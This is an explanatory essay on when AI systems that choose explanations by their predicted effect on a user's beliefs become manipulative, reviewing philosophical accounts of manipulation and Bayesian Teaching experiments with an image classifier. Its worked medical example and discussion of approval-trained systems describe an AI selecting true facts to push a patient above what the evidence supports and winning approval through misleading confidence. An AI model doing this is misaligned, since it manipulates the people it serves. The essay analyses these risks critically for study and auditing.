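# When choosing explanations by their predicted effect on beliefs becomes manipulation

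## How a system chooses an explanation by its predicted effect

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Without an explanation, a neural network may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and give the radiologist no reasons to check. A popular kind of explanation is the feature explanation, a list of weights showing how much each input (such as a region of an image or a word in a document) counted towards the output. LIME and SHAP are two standard methods of computing these weights. Other methods show the user a few training examples that shaped the output. An explanation is faithful if it shows what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still convince people, which matters because they sometimes follow an AI's advice when it is wrong (called overreliance).

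Before showing an explanation, some systems also predict how each available one would change what this particular user believes or decides. They then show the one whose predicted effect is closest to a chosen result. An explanation chosen this way is belief-targeted. A good teacher does much the same when picking the example most likely to clear up a pupil's confusion, and so does a salesman when picking the fact most likely to close the sale. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, meaning influence that wrongs a person by the way it works.

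### The four parts and the rule

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe explanation as an act by which an explainer shifts someone else's beliefs, and they break it into four parts. The candidate set contains the explanations among which the system may choose; for an image classifier it might be every possible set of three training images. The user model is the system's predictor of what a user will believe or decide after a given explanation. The target is the belief or decision that the selection tries to bring about. The selection rule compares the forecasts with the target and settles which explanation the user sees. In its general form it reads:

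> From the candidate set C, choose the x for which P(b | u, x) lies closest to t.

Here x is an explanation, u is the user, b is the belief in question and t is the target. P(b | u, x) is the user model's forecast of how strongly this user will believe b after seeing x. For a yes-or-no decision, P(b | u, x) is the probability that the user says yes, and t is usually 1.

Yang and colleagues use a probabilistic version, in which the chance of showing x is proportional to P(b | u, x) × P(x). The extra term, P(x), is a weight set in advance for each explanation, which designers use to favour explanations that are simpler or take less effort. If all the weights are equal and the system always chooses the top-scoring x, this becomes the general rule with t = 1.

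On this account, every XAI method has a user model, even if its designers never wrote one down. LIME fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's behaviour around one case, so its implied user reads the formula's weights and adds them up. SHAP makes the same additive assumption but adds two conditions that together allow only one set of weights, which leaves nothing to select. RISE explains an image label by covering parts of the image, and its stand-in for the user is the classifier itself, run on what remains visible. None of these stand-ins is much like a person, so the term "belief-targeted explanation" fits best when the system predicts how an actual user will respond.

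Yang and colleagues measure an explanation's success by how far it moves the user's belief in the desired direction. Their intended direction is a good one, towards a more accurate picture of the AI system, but the formula does not require it. The same calculation works with any other proposition in place of b.

### Why explanations leave things out

A cautious designer could have the explainer show everything instead of selecting causes, which can work for very small systems. *Explainable AI* (2017) allows that some models may be simple enough to make selection pointless, and that a good picture can display many causes at once, but it recommends selecting when there are more than a handful. People also select when they explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people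 rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and tailor the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

The causes an explanation includes depend on its audience. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, because each cites the part of the same causal story that their usual listeners need for a decision. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would not help. *Explaining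 Explanations in AI* (2018) describes explainers as leaving out causes that are irrelevant to the purposes of the explainer or the recipient. This raises a difficulty, since the two may want different things.

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the classic description of cooperative talk, proposes that people in conversation follow a set of maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, then called that too narrow, because people also talk to influence or direct what others do. Listeners who expect speakers to follow the maxims infer more than they hear. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), one person says "I'm low on gas" and another replies that there is a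 station around the corner. The first person concludes that the station is open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Someone who knew the station was shut could give the same reply and mislead the driver without saying anything false. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

Later researchers turned these maxims into formulas and tested them. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) ties truthfulness to the listener's beliefs and relevance to the listener's actions. Participants in its experiments weighed both, and traded some of one for the other when the two conflicted.

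Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, in *Do as I explain*, applied the idea to explanations with 590 participants and an imaginary game show. In one version a team scores only if a blue switch and an orange switch both come on. The blue one comes on 80% of the time, the orange one 20%. Both have just come on, and a teammate who doesn't know these odds asks why the team scored. In the next round she may turn on one switch by hand. Both switches caused the point, but the orange one is the useful one to name: if she turns it on, the team has an 80% chance of scoring again, against 20% if she turns on the blue. Participants could name either switch or call both explanations equally good. The formula for the value of an answer was

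> λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy

with relevance defined as the reward the teammate could expect after acting on the answer. Across twelve conditions this formula's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, against 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. The best-fitting λ was 0.84, a heavy weight on usefulness. "Accuracy" has a narrow meaning here, though. No answer on offer was false, and an answer counted as accurate only if it declined to single out one of two real causes. So the participants were trading completeness for usefulness. None of them had to choose between a useful falsehood and a useless truth.

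Harding and colleagues give an example in which the gap between informing and helping can be calculated. A thatched house burns during a drought, and Bob, a neighbour who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, either one suffices, or it takes both. In fact it takes both, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true. Each rules out exactly one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But Bob also has to decide whether to replace his own roof. Keeping it is worth +1 if thatch is harmless and −1 if it isn't, while replacing it is worth 0. After hearing about the thatch, he expects −1 from keeping the roof, and after hearing about the drought, he expects −1/3.

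Someone who calculated perfectly would replace the roof either way, but the model allows for people who err more often when the options look close. With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, Bob replaces the roof 62% of the time if he hears nothing, 73% if he hears about the thatch, and 58% if he hears about the drought. The remark about the drought is true, but it leaves him slightly worse off than if he had heard nothing.

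The speaker in this model would never make that remark, because Harding and colleagues assume that she is perfectly cooperative and has no goals of her own. They say later work could drop this assumption. Without it, a thatcher who wanted to keep Bob's business could run the same calculation and tell him about the drought.

### A worked example

In a small medical example, a patient gives a treatment a 50% chance of helping, or odds of 1 to 1. Four true, independent facts bear on the question. Fact A multiplies the odds by 3, fact B by 2, and facts C and D by 1/2 each. Together, the four facts multiply the odds by 1.5, giving odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance. The screen has room for only two facts, so there are six candidate pairs.

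| Facts shown | Odds multiplied by | Forecast belief | Belief if the patient ignores A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 86% | 67% |
| A and C | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| A and D | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| B and C | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| B and D | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| C and D | 1/4 | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the target is a belief of 60%, which is what all the evidence supports. The system shows A and C (A and D would do equally well), and the patient reaches 60% after seeing half the evidence. Now suppose the target is acceptance of the treatment, and that patients accept more readily the more they expect it to help. The system shows A and B, and belief rises to about 86%. Only the target differs between the two cases; the candidate set and user model are the same, and every statement shown is true. A truth constraint (a rule that limits which explanations a system may give) would allow both if it checked only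 the individual facts, though stricter constraints can distinguish them.

The forecast may also be wrong. Suppose the patient ignores A, perhaps because it comes from a trial that the manufacturer paid for. A system with a target of 60%, whose model of the patient misses this, still shows A and C. Only C affects the patient's belief, which falls to 33%, further from 60% than it was at the start. With an accurate model, the system would have shown A and B, which gives 67%, the closest available. A system whose target is acceptance shows that same pair to everyone, so someone who saw only the screen could not tell which target the system had.

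Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate user model produces unreliable and confusing explanations, and that a system that always picks the top-scoring candidate will repeat the model's mistakes every time. They suggest drawing explanations at random in proportion to their scores. If "the treatment helps" is the belief to promote and all six pairs start with equal weight, the pair A and B would be drawn 26% of the time and the pair C and D 6%. Random drawing performs less well when the user model is perfect, but it produces evidence about whether explanations work as predicted. For the same reason, they want designers to test user models on explanations predicted to harm understanding as well as on those predicted to help. They also recommend building known human biases into the model, such as the tendency to learn more from information that supports what one already believes. A system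 could use this information to work around the bias or to exploit it.

Another simplification in the table is that the patient takes each fact at face value and infers nothing from the facts left out. Real listeners often do infer something from omissions. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob has arrived late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he also forgot, and he asks a friend why Charlie is cross. When the friend answers "Because you were late", Bob concludes that the birthday is not the trouble, since the friend would otherwise have mentioned it. A patient who trusted the system in the same way could conclude from hearing only A and B that there is no serious reason against the treatment, and end up above 86%.

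### Three kinds of target

The systems researchers have tested differ most in their goals. Some choose explanations that give users an accurate understanding of the AI, so that they can predict what a classifier will do, including its mistakes. Yang and colleagues connect this goal with auditing, where the user already knows the right answers and needs to find where the classifier's answers differ.

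Other systems choose explanations that will get the user to agree with the AI's recommendation. Yang and colleagues endorse a similar aim, leading the user to the correct answer, for cases where the AI has better access to the facts than the user. The two aims match when the AI is right. When it is wrong, an explanation chosen to win agreement leads to overreliance, and a more accurate user model makes the damage worse.

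The target can also be an opinion chosen by whoever instructs the system, such as an operator, a client or an experimenter. The system then looks for whatever is likely to move the user towards that opinion. The opinion need not describe how the AI works or match the AI's best estimate of the facts.

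## Four tests for telling manipulation from information

In the medical example, facts A and B together raise a patient's belief in a treatment to 86%, although all four facts support only 60%. Both facts are true, and the patient may be glad to have them. Whether the system that picked them has manipulated her depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. They usually distinguish it from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons she can inspect and reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement.

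Explanations can't avoid leaving things out, but it doesn't follow that a designer may leave things out to get a result. The system's designers might object that someone had to choose, since the screen has no room for everything. Defenders of nudges (changes in the presentation of options that predictably shift choices without removing any) similarly argue that a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first, so she may as well start with the one that leads to the better decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

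### Bypassing or damaging reason

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. If rational persuasion works through someone's reasoning, its opposite should go around it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way most people imagine, where someone is shown a message to drink Coke, too briefly to notice, and buys one without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.

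Everyday manipulation rarely bypasses deliberation, though. A daughter who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought hard about it. The literal definition therefore excludes most of the tactics on the list. A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation would include graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and wearing a suit to an interview.

Several philosophers have responded that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the manipulator uses a person's ability to reason to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. Suppose a candidate with no religious belief uses biblical phrases in his speeches so that religious voters will think he shares their faith. He depends on their ability to draw that inference. An unsolved problem for this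 view is which reasons count. They might be the ones that serve a person's interests, the ones she would accept on reflection or the ones that morality gives her, and an influence could make her respond worse to one kind but better to another.

A written explanation can't literally bypass reason, because the reader first has to understand it. Under the literal definition, even an invented explanation wouldn't count as manipulation, which is a good reason to prefer Renzo's. Under his definition, it matters what belief the designers were aiming for. The patient who sees A and B arrives at 86% because she multiplies the odds correctly. If the designers knew about C and D and wanted her to accept, they used her sound reasoning to make her more confident than the evidence supports. If they wanted her at 60% and showed her A and C, the same reasoning led her to the belief she would have reached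 with the full evidence.

### Trickery

Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray by giving that person beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator does not consider ideal for them. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago deliberately violates all of these ideals in *Othello*. He gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy he knows is groundless, and keeps his attention on a handkerchief.

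The phrase "as the manipulator sees it" makes manipulation resemble lying, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* lists as an attraction of Noggle's view. Just as someone who passes on a falsehood he believes isn't lying, someone who passes on a bad reason he thinks is good isn't manipulating. The account also explains how a person can manipulate with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes. This is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

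Nagging is a difficulty for this view, because a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. Noggle answers in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that such pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement. Trickery and pressure would then both be attempts to get someone to make a mistake. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) sets out the resulting theory, which Noggle also defended in a 2025 book. The theory fits a parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea, but it fits less well when the parent calmly decides that buying the phone is worth it for some peace.

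With explanations, the more pressing problem is whose standard determines whether a belief is faulty. Suppose a hospital's staff sincerely believe that facts C and D are worthless. They would then think 86% is the correct belief, so on Noggle's 1996 definition they could show every patient only A and B without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, think it matters whether the belief is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Outsiders can apply Hanna's version by checking the belief against the evidence, but to apply Noggle's they have to find out what the designers believed.

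The definition also has a comparative form. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a manipulator makes another person's attitudes fit the manipulator's own standards less closely than they otherwise would. Under this version, the same two facts can mislead one patient and help another. Both patients start at 50%, and the right figure is 60%. A patient who takes every fact at face value moves to 86%, which is 26 points too high. One who ignores fact A moves to 67%, which is 7 points too high but closer than before.

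### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll and colleagues quote a fuller version, in which the manipulator influences people by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities".

The three philosophers argue for their view with two cases. In the first, a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink, and her friends parade the finest ones in front of her. She can see what they are doing, so if she drinks, the decision is still hers. In the second, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and stays sober, which she agrees is the better choice, but she would feel manipulated if she found out why the articles had appeared.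 This case is very close to a belief-targeted explanation because her friends chose sound information for its predicted effect on her, and she has no complaint about the result.

They object to such influence because it undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, summarises the argument that hidden influence can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen, or to act for reasons that aren't really their own.

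Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes cases of manipulation that isn't hidden. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, knows why she sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, but the ads make her doubt herself. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride would no longer count as manipulation once the buyer saw through it. People who failed to notice manipulation would then share the blame for it, and governments could tell the public to be more alert, which is easier than restraining the salesmen.

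Susser and his co-authors reply that in cases of open influence like the guilt trip, the father coerced his daughter if she couldn't resist, and persuaded her with a bad reason if she could. Carroll and colleagues make similar distinctions. This reply works fairly well for the father but badly for Zaire, because nobody coerced her and a picture of a pram is hardly a reason.

Susser and his co-authors don't require people to understand every psychological mechanism behind an influence. It is enough that smokers can guess roughly why a graphic warning is on the packet. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there, the influence would have been hidden. The patient looking at A and B can read both facts, but she can't see the other five pairs, the forecast or the target, and she probably assumes that A and B are the two most important facts. So an unannounced selection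 is hidden whether the target is 60% or acceptance.

The selection rule would no longer be hidden if the patient were told, "We show the two facts most likely to make you accept," even if the patient ignored this and still arrived at 86%. A vaguer notice might not be enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be unaware of a system's decision procedure, its training or its very existence, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters.

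### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative is about the influencer's attitude towards reasons. On his definition, someone manipulates a person when

1. he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for it.

Roughly, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk at first called such influence careless, but *Rethinking Manipulation* dropped that word because it suggested lazy people, when many manipulators are clever schemers. Claudia Mills had made a similar point in 1995, writing that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

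The definition covers the father and the baby advertisements without requiring anyone to be unaware of what is happening, and it doesn't depend on how alert the victim is. It also distinguishes caring whether a person has good reasons from caring whether she sees them. Parents of small children, and officials who design nudges for people's own good, often care only whether the person has good reasons.

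An obvious objection is that Klenk's definition is far too broad, since it covers most selling and a good deal of parenting. Klenk accepts this breadth. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that it is often permissible, as with young children. His account is therefore good for identifying manipulation, but most people use the word as a criticism, and they need a further argument to show that what he identifies is wrong.

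Taken alone, the general selection rule is indifferent in exactly his sense, because it does not distinguish a reason from a slogan. If a photograph of a smiling doctor had the best predicted effect, the patient would see the photograph. Any concern for reasons has to come from the designers' choice of candidates. Designers who admit only facts that bear on the treatment, and who would remove a fact that turned out to be irrelevant, do care whether the screen reveals reasons.

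The indifference and trickery accounts classify some cases differently. Suppose the sincere hospital lets its system use anything that works, including photographs, and the system happens to choose A and B. The staff aren't tricking anyone, since they consider the resulting belief correct, but they are indifferent to whether patients see the reasons for it. Now suppose a drug company knows all four facts and includes only real reasons in its candidate set. Klenk's condition concerns reasons for what the influencer wants, and A and B are real reasons to accept. The company can therefore leave out C and D without counting as manipulative under his definition, though on Noggle's account it is plainly manipulating. This looks like a gap in Klenk's wording, and extending the condition to include reasons against would close it.

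### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

These accounts mostly describe people with aims, which a formula doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps whichever gets more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a campaign manager had chosen them.

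Susser and his co-authors think manipulation has to be intentional. Other philosophers require less, even when the manipulator is a person. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they aren't aware of this aim. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

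Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not refer to consciousness. They distinguish intent from an incentive, which exists whenever influencing people would raise the system's reward in training, whether or not the system learns to do it. Systems trained on human approval have an incentive to win that approval by any means available, such as using an authoritative tone when the answer is wrong. This incentive can arise without anyone planning it, but Carroll and colleagues still hold designers responsible for it.

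They see problems with both requiring intent and leaving it out. If intent isn't required, a system that tried things at random and once influenced someone in a covert and harmful way would count as a manipulator, even if it never did so again. But requiring intent means someone has to measure it, and researchers don't agree on how. Under one proposal they discuss, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action, roughly, if it had alternatives and none of them was better according to its own model of the world and its own goal.

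This is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can simply read off its goal and world model. It is unusually easy to apply to belief-targeted explanation, where the candidate set lists the alternatives, the user model predicts the effect of each, and the target is the goal. A system that shows A and B because that pair has the best forecast intends the patient's acceptance in this limited sense. Sometimes the software even has a counterpart to Noggle's condition. If the system stores its own estimate that the treatment has a 60% chance of helping, but aims for the patient to believe 86%, an auditor can find the mismatch.

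Klenk suggests that all influence by machines may be manipulative, because a machine that can't understand what a reason is can't aim to reveal one. He supported this by saying that most AI systems can't comprehend causality. That argument is dated, since language models now produce and criticise long chains of reasoning, but it still applies to a rule that only compares forecasts. A less sweeping option in the Stanford entry is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designers took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This seems the most useful answer for belief-targeted explanation, because people choose the target and the candidate explanations.

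### Persuasion with facts

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues of Google DeepMind avoid much of this dispute by focusing on what a system relies on to persuade. Rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative AI exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. They also separate harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process, and think that existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes. If a chatbot exploited someone's biases to get her to stop smoking, they would still want to examine its methods, even if the outcome were entirely good for her.

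Their distinction combines elements of the bypassing and trickery accounts, and it works well for invented statistics or false urgency. It is less clear about cases where someone selects which true facts to show. A and B are relevant facts, and the patient's arithmetic is sound. Whether the screen "misrepresents information" depends on whether showing only two of the four facts can count as misrepresentation when both are true.

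AI systems seem to persuade best with facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political topics with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. The small effect of tailoring suggests that a selector of political arguments may not need a detailed user model. Simon contrasts deception with persuasion, described as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but readers can only inspect the facts they are shown.

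### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can also discourage people from looking for the missing facts. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat the feeling of understanding as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough. They need such a signal because nobody can look into everything. But someone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws. In later work, Nguyen adds that limited beings have to use such shortcuts, although people often condemn those who fall victim to them. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that the experience of clarity can in certain cases compel belief.

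This is a problem even when the resulting belief is accurate. The patient who sees A and C arrives at the correct figure, 60%. But if the two facts fit together so neatly that the matter feels settled, she won't ask about B and D, and she may pay less attention to a fifth fact next week. The selection rule doesn't account for this because it includes no forecast of whether she would keep asking. And if clear explanations change beliefs more than untidy ones, the rule will tend to select them, even if nobody decided to exploit the feeling that the matter is settled.

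### Four questions for any system

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats it as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without a definition and instead identify the feature that prompted the complaint, then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The four accounts are useful in this way even if none is right about every case, because each supplies a question to which a "yes" counts towards manipulation.

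1. **Reasoning:** Does the explanation leave the user worse at judging the matter, or less inclined to look further?
2. **Trickery:** Do the people who set the target consider the resulting belief false or lopsided?
3. **Hiddenness:** Is the user unaware that someone chose the explanation for its effect, and unable to find out easily?
4. **Indifference:** Would the system have shown it even if it gave the user no reason for the belief or decision?

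The table applies these questions to three versions of the medical system. The sincere hospital and the drug company both want acceptance and show A and B, but only the company says how it selected them. The tutor wants patients at 60%, chooses only among relevant facts, and shows A and C without saying how it selected them.

| Question | Sincere hospital | Candid drug company | Silent tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
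| Reasoning | Yes | Yes, unless the notice puts her on guard | No, if she keeps asking questions |
| Trickery | No | Yes | No |
| Hiddenness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference | Yes | No | No |

The hospital's good faith counts in its favour only on the test for trickery. The company passes the test for hiddenness because it is candid, but candour doesn't excuse a target it knows is too high. The tutor seems the most innocent of the three, and an announcement would remove the only clear "yes" against it.

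Each question needs different evidence. To test for reasoning, researchers can compare users' beliefs with what the full evidence supports and check whether users ask for more information. To test for trickery, they need the designers' records or the system's stored estimate. To test for hiddenness, they can examine the interface and ask users what they noticed, though Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Indifference is hard to establish in a person but fairly easy to test in software. An auditor can add a candidate text that is irrelevant to the decision but has a better predicted effect on beliefs than any other candidate, then check whether the system shows it.

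## Examples chosen to teach people what a classifier will do

Bayesian Teaching explains an AI system with examples, chosen by predicting what a learner would conclude from them. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used it to explain ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories such as "barn" and "flagpole". They wanted people to predict which label the network would give a photograph, including when that label was wrong. They were therefore teaching a fact about the AI, which anyone can check by running the network.

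### How the system picks its examples

The rule is the probabilistic version of the general selection rule, with equal starting weights for every set of examples:

> P(examples | label, photo) ∝ f(label | photo, examples)

Here "label" is the network's own answer, right or wrong. The forecast f is the probability that a simulated learner, after seeing these examples, gives the photo that label. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

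One trial used a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, which ResNet-50 labels "flagpole". It works like this:

1. The system takes the photo, the network's answer (flagpole) and the alternative (barn).
2. It assembles candidate sets from the network's training images, each with two flagpoles and two barns. Around 100 billion sets are possible, so it searches a random sample of about a million.
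3. For each set, the simulated learner measures how well the photo fits with the two flagpoles and how well it fits with the two barns. The forecast is the flagpole score divided by the sum of both scores. If the photo fits the flagpoles nine times as well, the forecast is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.
4. The system picks a set with a high forecast. In the experiment, "helpful" examples were those with a forecast above 80%.
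5. The participant sees the photo and the four examples, and says which label she thinks the network chose.

Participants with the full explanation also saw a saliency map for each image, a feature explanation that marks the pixels that counted most towards a label. The system makes these maps essentially as RISE does, by averaging 1,000 random masks and giving more weight to those under which the network gives the label a high probability. On the barn photo, the map emphasises the weathervane more than the building, a clue that the network may have detected a flagpole.

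The simulated learner is nearly a copy of ResNet-50, the network it helps to explain. It uses the same image features but learns the two categories from only four examples. The researchers chose it because ResNet-50 learned from human labels and predicts them well. But it doesn't represent what a person thinks the photo shows separately from how she thinks a machine will classify it.

### Assuming the AI sees what you see

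The researchers analysed the answers of 631 people recruited online, who each judged 150 photographs. ResNet-50 had labelled 100 of these wrongly and 50 correctly. The high share of errors suits a test of belief change because, as Yang and colleagues note in their general account, an explanation can't show any benefit for someone who already holds the target belief.

The 15 conditions varied three things. The categories had either their real names or the labels "Category A" and "Category B". Participants saw no examples, helpful examples, or "random" examples whose forecasts ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. They also saw either no saliency maps or maps in one of two visual styles, which worked about equally well. The instructions described the network as a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and participants did not learn during the task whether their guesses were right.

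The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photo and category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps. The table shows how often each group and two imaginary participants predicted the network's label.

| | All 150 photos | The 100 it got wrong | The 50 it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49.8% | 32.5% | 85.3% |
| Full explanation | 55.0% | 44.0% | 78.9% |
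| Someone guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who always expects the true label | 33% | 0% | 100% |

Without an explanation, people did no better overall than chance, but their answers followed a pattern. They were closest to those of the last imaginary participant, who sees a barn and assumes that the robot sees one too. Yang and colleagues call this habit belief projection. It was stronger for familiar categories, where people are most sure of the answer themselves. Familiarity made them better at predicting the network's correct labels and worse at predicting its mistakes.

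A rival explanation is that people expect the classifier to be right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI performs relative to themselves. When someone can plainly see a barn, they make the same guess whether they expect the classifier to agree with them or to be right, so the photographs can't easily separate the two explanations.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make economic choices with no right answer and then predict what GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, would choose on a user's behalf. When asked how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger, people gave 27 on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems that people both answered and predicted, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than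 to the model's. Individuals also projected their own tastes onto the model, so generous people expected it to be generous. More experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce this projection. People projected about as much onto other people as onto the AI, but their predictions of other people were much more accurate.

### A modest gain that depends on the error rate

With the full explanation, a participant caught about eleven more of the network's 100 errors and missed about three more of its 50 correct answers. The net gain depends on how often the network errs. If the network had been wrong on half the photos, the same rates would have raised agreement from 58.9% to 61.4%. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, agreement would have fallen from 80% to 75%. The gains and losses would cancel out for a classifier that is right about 64% of the time.

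So part of the improvement comes from people being readier to expect mistakes. This can still be useful, since a missed error in a medical scan may do far more harm than a false alarm. But even with the full explanation, people missed more than half of the errors. In their general account, Yang and colleagues give catching 95% of an AI's mistakes as an example of a standard for high-stakes work.

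The improvement in spotting errors seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across all conditions, people who saw maps were better at predicting the network's mistakes and worse at predicting its correct answers. Showing examples had no significant effect on either. Among people who saw examples, helpful sets roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random sets when the network was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories, such as two breeds of terrier that a participant couldn't tell apart.

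This weakens the case for using Bayesian Teaching to correct belief projection. The system selected example images for their predicted effect on a learner, but they mostly helped people in cases where projection would have given the right answer anyway. The maps did correct projection, but RISE produces nearly the same maps without modeling a human learner.

### Predicting which examples will mislead

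A user model should also identify bad explanations. In a second study, 74 people saw a photo, its category and two pairs of example images, and chose the pair they thought had influenced the AI more. They preferred helpful pairs to randomly drawn ones only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but preferred them to pairs with a forecast below 20% in 64% of cases. People can therefore recognise some of the difference, although preferring a pair isn't the same as learning from it.

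The main experiment gives a better test, because the random sets covered the whole range of forecasts. When the network had labelled a photograph correctly, the higher a set's forecast, the more people predicted the network's actual label. When the network was wrong, the forecasts had no detectable relationship with what people predicted. The data therefore support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the system can predict which explanations will improve or impair people's judgement only for the photographs that the network labelled correctly, which were a third of the total.

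Three of the same researchers, Yang, Folke and Shafto, later criticised this user model in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022). They say that its predictions correlated only weakly with human responses and that it left out belief projection. Their replacement starts from what people predict without an explanation. It then compares the saliency map with maps that other people drew to show which regions matter for each label. If the map looks more like people's drawings for "quill" than their drawings for "toaster", the predicted belief moves towards "quill". Suppose someone gives "quill" a 30% chance and "toaster" 70%, and the model treats this map as four times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster". The odds of "quill" rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is a 63% chance.

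They tested the new model on 89 photos, 59 of which the network had labelled wrongly. Participants who saw no explanation expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time, which is consistent with the earlier finding. Maps improved people's predictions by 8 percentage points on average, but made them worse for 33 of the photos. The new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy on each photo. Some of that correlation comes from starting with real people's guesses about the same photos, though adding the maps did improve the model's predictions. The method is also laborious, because people have to draw maps for every photo.

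### A trial with radiologists

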